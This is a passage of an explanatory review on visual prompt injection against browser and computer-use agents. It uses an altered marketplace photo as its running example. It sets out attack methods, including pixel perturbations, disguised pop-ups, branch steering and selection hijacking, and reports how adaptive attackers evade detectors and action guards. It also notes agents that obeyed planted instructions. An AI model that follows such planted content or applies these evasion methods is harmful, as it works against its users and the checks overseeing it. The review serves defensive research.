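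| Harmless screenshot | 0.3% | 17% | 14% |

The GPT-4o detector was good at finding explicit instructions but missed almost all the altered photos, which don't visibly contain any.

SnapGuard's 75% for altered photos applies only when it checks the photo on its own. When the photo was part of a screenshot, SnapGuard flagged 13% of the attacked pages and 14% of the harmless ones, so an alarm was no evidence of an altered photo. The combined detector did no better. SnapGuard calculates one value of φ for the whole screenshot, which a photo filling less than 5% of the screenshot can hardly change. A marketplace that checks each upload separately would avoid this problem, at least until attackers learned to prepare for the check.

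Text detectors had a similar weakness when they checked captions generated from altered photos. The best detector flagged 40% of the captions that contained an explicit instruction and none of the others, which made up about two thirds of the total. An ordinary sentence about a red bicycle, for example, doesn't look suspicious unless the detector can compare it with the photo.

Training detectors on example attacks mostly helped them catch attacks of the same kind. One text classifier trained on planted forum posts caught 90% of similar posts but none of the other attacks.

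In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this with far more varied training data. They assembled about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. On the imitation platforms, the attacks appeared in user-generated content such as posts, messages and product descriptions. WARD takes the user's request, the page's text and structure, and the screenshot. It outputs a verdict, the location of any attack and a short explanation.

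Planted text can also mislead the detector. WARD's detection rate fell as low as 17% in one test before Cao and colleagues trained it to resist such text, and was 100% in every test afterwards.

WARD also caught every attack in four published collections that weren't part of its training data. On 802 ordinary tasks, it wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of the agent's steps. It is a small model that finishes in under 2.5 seconds. The agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds to choose an action, so WARD can run alongside them without slowing them down.

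Cao and colleagues concede that WARD may not work against imperceptible pixel changes such as WebInject's. They consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs a model to compute them on, control over how the page is displayed, and a separate calculation for each page. These conditions apply to WebInject, but less so to an attack through a seller's photo. WebMirage also required the agent's model, but its attacker controlled only one picture, and the same picture worked on many arrangements of the page.

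### Checking the action instead of the page

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, a guard that checks each action before the agent carries it out. DeAction receives the user's request, a summary of the agent's earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action. The action passes if it serves the user's request rather than somebody else's instruction and has no consequences the user wouldn't want, even if a better action is available.

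DeAction uses a quick check to approve obvious steps, such as opening the email program when the user wants to send an email. Any other action gets a longer analysis, in which a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the result and compares it with the request. If DeAction rejects the action, it sends its reasons back to the agent, which can then propose another. In the tests, the agent could make up to three corrections.

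The attacks in these tests were instructions planted in web content.

| Agent | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The agents also completed more of their tasks under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 44% to 76%. The checks took 7.2 seconds per step on average, about a quarter of the total time, because DeAction can't start until the agent has proposed an action.

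DeAction offers less protection when the agent has misread a photo. If the user wants a red bicycle and an altered photo makes a blue one look red to the agent, the agent's proposal to open that listing fits the request. DeAction's model would catch the mistake only if it recognised from the same photo that the bicycle is blue. When Wu and colleagues gave a checker the same false caption as the agent, the attack succeeded more often than it did without a checker. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions sometimes got past DeAction, and that it could misjudge what a click at particular screen coordinates would do.

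### Telling the agent to ignore instructions

Adding a warning to the agent's instructions takes almost no effort, but it has achieved little in most tests. Wu and colleagues tried two warnings against altered photos that produced false captions. One told GPT-4o to ignore planted instructions and to trust the picture over the text when they disagreed. The other told it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict or a planted instruction. Without a warning, 31% of attacks succeeded, and neither warning lowered that rate.

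Warnings weren't much more effective against visible text. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a warning lowered the attack success rate from 33.7% to 33.0% for one agent and from 77.0% to 75.0% for another. Ning and colleagues measured a larger drop, from 32% to 24%, on OpenCUA-72B.

Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, had more success with worked examples, each pairing a screenshot with a model answer that first listed anything suspicious and then chose an action. On GPT-4o, a few such examples cut the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%, a reduction of 91.2%. An instruction to ignore pop-ups reduced it by only 7.6%. The defence worked better when the agent looked for risks before planning its action.

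The examples showed the same kinds of attack that the researchers then tested, so the result mainly shows that an agent can learn to recognise kinds of attack it has already seen. Examples would probably not help with an altered photo that the agent interprets as an ordinary picture of a red bicycle.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which the attacker prepared without knowing the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) presents AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that also tests defences against adaptive attacks. The paper cites earlier work in which attackers who knew the defences bypassed 12 text-based ones that had seemed robust against fixed attacks.

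AdaptiveVPI places pop-ups on imitations of ten websites. The pop-ups look like routine notices, and the screenshot doesn't show where their buttons lead. An attack counts as a *compromise* if the agent requests the attacker's file, types into the attacker's sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

Zhang and colleagues tested each defence in 540 runs with a browser agent that receives a screenshot and a list of page elements, and in 540 runs with an agent that receives only the screenshot. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacker knew the defence and had at most ten tries to prepare each page. The table gives compromise rates.

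| Defence | Browser agent, fixed attack | Browser agent, adaptive attack | Screen-only agent, fixed attack | Screen-only agent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Three warning prompts | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
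| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Most defences barely helped, even against fixed attacks. SnapGuard helped the most, but nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check, apparently not from recognising the deceptive requests. Uniform borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most pages below the check's threshold. With the screen-only agent, SnapGuard often reacted only when the agent reached the attacker's nearly empty sign-in or permission page. That was early enough to stop the sign-in and permission attacks, but a download needed only one click on the pop-up, and about 73% of the download attacks succeeded.

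In a separate test, WARD reduced compromise to 0% when pop-ups stated a harmful request openly, but it missed most pop-ups that looked routine. Cao and colleagues had reported that an adaptive attacker with ten tries got past WARD in at most 5.6% of cases. However, their test only counted attacks that another model had accepted as valid malicious instructions, which may have excluded many innocent-looking notices. WARD's main problem in AdaptiveVPI was probably the disguise rather than the attacker's adaptation, since it had already failed against the fixed pop-ups.

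The DeAction results are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues ran the guard on Qwen3-VL-8B as well. Ning and colleagues had used the much stronger GPT-5.1 Instant and found that detection got notably worse when a weaker model did the longer analysis.

When the attacker knew the defence, the average compromise rate was about 92% for both kinds of agent. Evasion does not account for all of the increase. One simple image classifier had raised no alarms against the fixed pop-ups, so there was nothing to evade, yet the browser agent's compromise rate with that classifier still rose from 89.3% to 95.6%. The adapted pages were evidently also more convincing to the agent, which could explain a rise of a few percentage points but not SnapGuard's rise of 65.

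Switching to another model offered little protection. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other open models with the same defences in place. Average compromise rates were between 84% and 95%.

### From pop-ups to photos

AdaptiveVPI covers only pop-ups, and Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel changes, so it doesn't provide a success rate for uploaded photos. A pop-up has a working button and seems to require a response before the agent can continue, while a listing photo is one picture among many. A seller with an ordinary account also can't normally add a pop-up to a marketplace.

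Some of the findings probably apply to text in photos. The detectors did well on openly harmful instructions but badly on routine-looking ones, which a seller can also put on a photo. A detector that catches a fixed set of such photos may therefore miss those from a seller who has tested photos against it.

WAInjectBench and SnapGuard provide more direct evidence on perturbations. The detectors failed to pick out altered photos in screenshots, even though the attacker hadn't tried to evade detection.

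Action guards may do worse with photos than with pop-ups. DeAction was most effective when the harmful action had little to do with the user's task. Under adaptive attack, the browser agent granted an unwanted permission in 43.3% of the runs that tested this, compared with an overall compromise rate of 74.1%. Opening the wrong bicycle listing is much closer to what the user asked for, so a guard may be less likely to block it.

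### The cost of false alarms

A detector can catch more attacks if it raises more alarms. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages, the fixed pop-ups' success rate fell to 0% against both agents. But the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the screen-only agent and 76.7% with the browser agent, up from 1.1% for each. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% result is also weak evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

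Even a 1.1% false alarm rate can be disruptive. If a detector's mistakes are independent, the formula for repeated exposure to attacks also applies to false alarms. Over 50 harmless pages, it gives

1 − 0.989⁵⁰ ≈ 0.42

or a 42% chance of at least one interruption without any attack. At a rate of 0.25%, which is typical of WARD's results on ordinary tasks, the chance is about 12%.

The 1.1% comes from pages with pop-ups, so it may overstate the rate for ordinary browsing. None of the detectors raised an alarm in a separate set of 60 harmless runs with each agent, but a sample that small could easily miss a 1% rate.

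The problem is worse for detectors that check each item on a page separately. SnapGuard flagged 4% of harmless photos, so a page with 20 of them would trigger at least one false alarm about 56% of the time, again assuming independence. In a similar calculation for text, Liu and colleagues found that a 2.5% false alarm rate per passage became 15.5% per page, with an average of 6.7 passages per page.

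False alarms cluster on certain sites. In one test by Cao and colleagues, the smaller version of WARD wrongly flagged 1.84% of steps on a forum modelled on Reddit, 0.16% on a shopping site and none on a map site. Users may therefore see the most false alarms on sites full of strangers' posts, where they also most need a detector.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. In AdaptiveVPI, DeAction blocked an action in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent and in 5 of 60 with the screen-only agent. The benchmark ended each run at the first block, whereas DeAction normally lets the agent try again. Ning and colleagues found that DeAction flagged 16% of steps, but the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

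Software that asks about every alarm interrupts the user, who may start approving requests without reading them. If it silently skips the flagged listing instead, an honest seller may lose a sale without the seller or the user knowing why.

### Several imperfect layers

Developers can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. Google describes prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in its Chrome browser, and combines several defences, including limits on which sites the agent can use, to make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm".

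AdaptiveVPI doesn't rule out this argument. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence on its own and prepared the adaptive attacks separately for each one, so their results don't show that a single page could get past several defences at once. A seller who doesn't know which defences a buyer's agent uses would also have to guess what to prepare for. But ten tries per page is little work, particularly if one photo can reach many buyers.

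Chrome's layers of defense include a separate model that checks the agent's actions and is isolated from untrusted content. Because this model never receives the seller's photo, the photo can't mislead it directly. This avoids the problem Wu and colleagues found when the agent and its checker shared a false caption. The separate model could stop the agent from sending the user's emails to a stranger, however convincing the photo was.

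The isolated guard can't check the picture either. If it receives only the user's request for a red bicycle and the agent's proposal to buy item 21, it can't determine that item 21 is blue. Any description of the bicycle would have to come from the seller or from the agent, which has already processed the altered photo.

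## Training the model and limiting what the agent may do

Some malicious photos will get past any filter. Developers can therefore train the agent's model to treat page content as information, never as instructions. They can also limit what the agent may do, so that it can't do much damage if the model follows instructions in a photo.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that gives every program full control of the computer. Real operating systems give most programs fewer rights. The paper proposes that developers similarly rank the sources of a model's instructions and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

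OpenAI first tried training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using three ranks. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) announced a new training set. According to The Decoder, this version has four ranks, with the system's safety policies at the top, followed by the developer, the user and the tools.

A web page reaches an agent through a tool, so an instruction in the seller's photo ranks below the user's request for a red bicycle. But the model still has to recognise that the instruction came from the photo, and the tag on a screenshot doesn't identify that source.

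### How the laboratories train their agents

Anthropic described its training for browser agents in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It places injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. The company's own attacker still succeeded 8.0% of the time against the trained model alone, and 1.4% of the time once Anthropic added its other safeguards.

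OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a second model to attack the browser agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work.

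OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for each successful attack and the defenders for resisting attacks while still finishing the original task, which discourages them from refusing everything. On a copy of the scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer.

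Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google trained its Gemini model on known attacks. Google also uses *spotlighting*, which directs the model to strongly prefer the user's and system's instructions over anything on the page.

None of these accounts describes training on altered photos. Anthropic mentions manipulated images only as something its classifiers scan for. OpenAI's examples of what GPT-Red might control are a web page banner, an email body, a tool's output and part of a file. Simulated pages and banners may well reach the model as screenshots, so the training could have included text instructions in images. GPT-Red attacks by writing prompts, so its part of the training is less likely to have included computed image perturbations.

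### Why this training may not help against altered photos

Training a model on an instruction hierarchy can teach it not to follow orders in a photo, but a photo that only makes a blue bicycle look red contains no orders. This may be why GPT-4o resisted planted orders much better than false descriptions. The agent also can't ignore photos, because it needs them as evidence to find a red bicycle.

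A newer test with text exposed a similar weakness. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tried ten of their hardest attacks on Anthropic's models with the company's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both involving an email from an address that resembled a colleague's. The user had asked for a sales report to be sent and wanted the colleague to have it. The model's only mistake was sending it to the impostor. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but they show how an agent can do harm while trying to follow its user's request.

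Images that trigger a chosen click avoid the hierarchy in another way, by directly raising the probability that the model outputs the attacker's command, even when nothing in the image resembles an instruction. Further training changes the model's parameters, which could stop an image computed earlier from working. However, Han and colleagues found that their images usually kept working on newer versions of the same model.

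A developer could add altered photos to the training data and reward the model for describing them correctly. Researchers have tried this kind of adversarial training on image encoders, and it made them more resistant to altered images but less accurate on ordinary ones.

### Planning before looking at the page

Training can't guarantee how a model behaves, so some developers use the software around it to enforce limits on what it can do. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for this in its own products, saying that training and classifiers influence an agent, but fixed limits on its files, network and software should determine what it can access.

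One such design divides the agent between two models. A *planner* decides what to do and never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads the content but can't take any action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built a strict version for agents that operate a computer:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program before anyone opens a page. The program includes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login form.
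2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs a fact about the screen, it asks the quarantined model, which can see the screenshot.
3. The answer fills a gap in the program, such as the position of a button, or selects one of the branches that the planner has already written.

If the bicycle photo contains an instruction to email a stranger, the agent can't carry it out, because the program has no step for sending email and the photo can't add one.

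The planner has to anticipate so much that its programs averaged about 40 branches, and many tasks still failed. An ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks. With the new design, it completed 31 of them at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's main claim, that the design retains up to 57% of performance, is based on the five-attempt result and assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

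A photo can also influence the steps that are already in the program. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They altered the pixels of an advertising banner so that the quarantined model returned a position chosen by the attacker when the program called it to find where to click. A second model, which checked the answer against the screenshot and the instruction, didn't catch the error. In the bicycle case, the program would contain a step such as "open the best match", and the altered photo could determine which listing the agent opens.

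### Hiding what strangers wrote

A planner that can see part of the page has to guess less. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces other people's text and images with labelled placeholders. The planner sees the site's own menus and buttons, and it can query a quarantined model about one placeholder at a time. It must specify the type of answer, such as yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

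If the planner needs to know whether the bicycle in listing 21 is red, the software accepts only a yes or a no, so an instruction in the photo to email a stranger can't reach the planner. On ten websites that the researchers built, three agents completed about as many tasks with this defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate attack test, none of the planted instructions succeeded.

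The altered photo can still change the answer from "no" to "yes". Nikolić and colleagues call this *selection hijacking* when it leads the agent to act on the wrong item. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering, but some searches, such as one for red bicycles, should normally return several matches even without tampering.

Seip and colleagues try to close this gap with SA-CUA, which hides everything on the screen except the parts it has identified as the site's or program's own. When the quarantined model returns a value, the planner can't read it or base an important action on it until the software has verified it against an independent source. For example, if a forum post recommends software called termcolor, the agent can install it only if the name matches an expectation that came from trusted sources, without any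 influence from the post.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with Foerster and colleagues' design on 65 tasks in which planted text presented a harmful step as necessary. They also ran 36 ordinary tasks. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Design | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
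|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| Whole plan written in advance | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA preserved most of the agent's performance under attack but lost nearly half of its performance on ordinary tasks. In a test with GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 4.2 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, even after reusing earlier work where possible. In a test of its labelling, it hid 62% to 77% of the trusted items on the screen, because its designers preferred hiding harmless items to showing the planner untrusted text.

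Shopping is particularly difficult for SA-CUA. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find a laptop that meets some condition and buy it. Often only the seller's information shows whether a laptop qualifies, so SA-CUA has nothing to check it against. The same is true of a used bicycle, because no independent source lists its colour. SA-CUA wouldn't buy the bicycle, so it would be safe from the altered photo.

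Both masking designs depend on knowing which parts of a page strangers control. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a related system, uses handwritten rules for each application. Nikolić and colleagues would like site owners to label their own pages, but they also had a language model infer the labels from the page's structure. On three websites, the model missed 0% to 8.5% of the element types it should have hidden. When Seip and colleagues tested the same method, it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free-form items visible. Seip's team used a broader definition of untrusted content and counted individual items, which could explain part of the difference.

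### Limiting what the agent can click

Developers can also let an agent read the page directly but limit which buttons it can press. Setting these limits is hard because a command such as "click 21" might buy a product, reset a password or message a seller, depending on the page. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out what each button does before the agent sees it.

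For each button, link or form field, Prismata gives a language model the user's request and the chain of page code that leads from the top of the page to that element. The model decides whether the task needs the element. It receives nothing else from the page, so a seller's text elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision.

A second check goes down the same chain one layer at a time, looking for signs that other people's content is about to begin, such as the heading "Reviews". It then assigns a lower level of trust to everything below. The agent gets the stricter of the two permissions:

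permission = min(task check, source check)

Ordinary code removes content that the task doesn't need and rejects any click on an element that the agent isn't allowed to use.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata against pop-ups containing planted instructions, using an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
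|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The agent performs only slightly worse on ordinary tasks, though it was weak to begin with. In a separate comparison on 20 tasks, Prismata raised the total cost of model calls from about $1.11 to $1.62.

These results don't cover photos. Prismata works on text, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that altered images remain a threat to agents that process images. In principle, the code would still reject a click on a disabled button even if a photo had prompted it, but they didn't test this.

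Such a system is also poorly suited to a marketplace. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of other people's content on real pages, Villa and colleagues found that only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in. But on a classifieds site, the agent has to open sellers' listings to do its job.

### Keeping the agent to relevant sites

Browsers have long enforced the *same-origin policy*, which stops code from one site from reading or changing another site's content. If a user has a bank's page and a hostile page open, the hostile page can't read the account balance. But an AI agent that can see both pages could pass the balance to the hostile one.

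In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They made pages containing a *frame*, a section loaded from a different site, as advertisements often are. They then asked each agent about the page and checked whether it could read the frame and type into forms.

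Four products could do both: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. In these products, a successful injection on one page could expose data from another site. For example, the attacker could instruct the agent to include the frame's contents in a summary and enter that summary into a form that sends it to the attacker.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full data theft only on Atlas. When they asked the agents to do whatever a page instructed, Atlas complied and the other three refused. The researchers didn't try to develop a sophisticated injection, so those refusals are weak evidence of safety. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. They also used text on pages they controlled, so the study doesn't show that a seller could do the same with a photo.

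The other browsers were safer because their agents could do less. Firefox, for instance, gave its agent the text of the page only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) also concludes that the browser's existing same-origin policy is not enough to stop agents from moving data between sites without permission. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to the agents.

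Google has designed such an extension for Chrome. Parker describes a separate component that decides which sites are relevant to the user's task, without seeing untrusted web content. It keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where the agent may also click and type. The agent doesn't receive frames from any other site. Chrome also limits the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, since an attacker could otherwise get the agent to put private information into an address.

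The first release had only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. That might be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found Chrome's agent reading frames from other sites about two months after Google announced the design, but they couldn't see how it decided which sites were relevant.

For the bicycle search, the agent might be allowed to read and act on the classifieds site, only read a bicycle review site, and have no access to the user's email. A hostile photo then couldn't cause the agent to misuse the email account, but it could still cause the agent to misuse the classifieds site, because the task requires access to the site where the seller posted the photo.

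### Asking the user first

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't see. It also tries to pause before it completes a purchase, sends a message or takes another step with serious consequences. These confirmations supplement the isolated model that checks each action against the user's request. Parker gives no figures for how often any of Chrome's safeguards stop an attack or interfere with a legitimate task.

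Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some high-risk sites and has it ask before actions such as downloading a file. OpenAI advises Atlas users to read confirmation requests carefully, give the agent specific instructions, and keep it logged out of their accounts when the task allows. A logged-out agent can still search for bicycles but can't message sellers or buy anything from the user's account.

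People who see too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as *confirmation fatigue*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users don't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. In the earlier invented example, a hostile photo made one shopping trip in 5,000 go wrong. If the agent asks for approval twice on each trip, its users will see about 10,000 requests for every trip that goes wrong, and they could safely approve almost all of them without looking.

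People would give approval requests more attention if there were fewer of them, but the developer would then have to decide which actions don't need approval. Opening a listing seems harmless, and asking the user to approve each of two hundred listings would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Payments are easier to single out for approval because they are rarer and the user has an obvious reason to care about them.

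### One listing photo under these limits

Suppose the user asks an agent to find and buy a used red bicycle for less than $200. The agent is logged in to the classifieds site and has all the safeguards that Google describes for Chrome.

In the first attack, the seller's photo makes the agent try to send the user's home address to a stranger through the classifieds site's own messaging system. The limits on sites don't help, because the message never leaves that site. Two other safeguards can still stop the message without detecting anything wrong with the photo. The isolated checker can block it because the user asked for a bicycle and said nothing about writing to this person. If the checker misses it, the user should get a request to approve the message.

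The decision is harder if the user also asked the agent to arrange collection, because messaging the seller is then part of the task and the seller might reasonably need an address or phone number. A broad request makes more of the attacker's possible goals look legitimate, which is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to make requests specific.

In the second attack, the photo makes a blue bicycle look red to the agent. The isolated checker finds nothing wrong, because the site is allowed and the purchase appears to match the request. If the bicycle costs $350, ordinary software can detect that the price exceeds the $200 limit. A similar price check sharply reduced the success of PriceBlind, the attack that led agents to buy expensive products. If the bicycle costs $180, the last safeguard is the user, who can catch the error because the altered pixels don't change what a person sees.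 The user has a good chance of noticing that the bicycle is blue if the confirmation request shows the photo, but not if it only repeats the agent's mistaken description, as in "Buy the red bicycle for $180?"

The third attack is a form of preference manipulation in which a photo sways the agent's choice between acceptable products. Five sellers offer red bicycles for less than $200, and the altered photo makes the agent favour one that costs $20 more than an equally good rival. Every safeguard can work as intended and still allow the purchase, because the user asked the agent to buy a red bicycle on this site. The confirmation request shows a suitable bicycle at an acceptable price but not the other four, so the user has no reason to refuse.

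Villa and colleagues say Prismata is not meant to stop attacks of this kind, such as fake reviews that influence which product an agent buys. They consider fake reviews a problem for the platform's moderators.

A user can reduce the risk by asking the agent for a shortlist and making the final choice. The altered photo may still get the seller onto the list, but the user can compare the prices and pictures. This takes little effort for a bicycle the user will keep for years, but for a weekly grocery order with forty items, the user would have to do much of the shopping they wanted to hand over.
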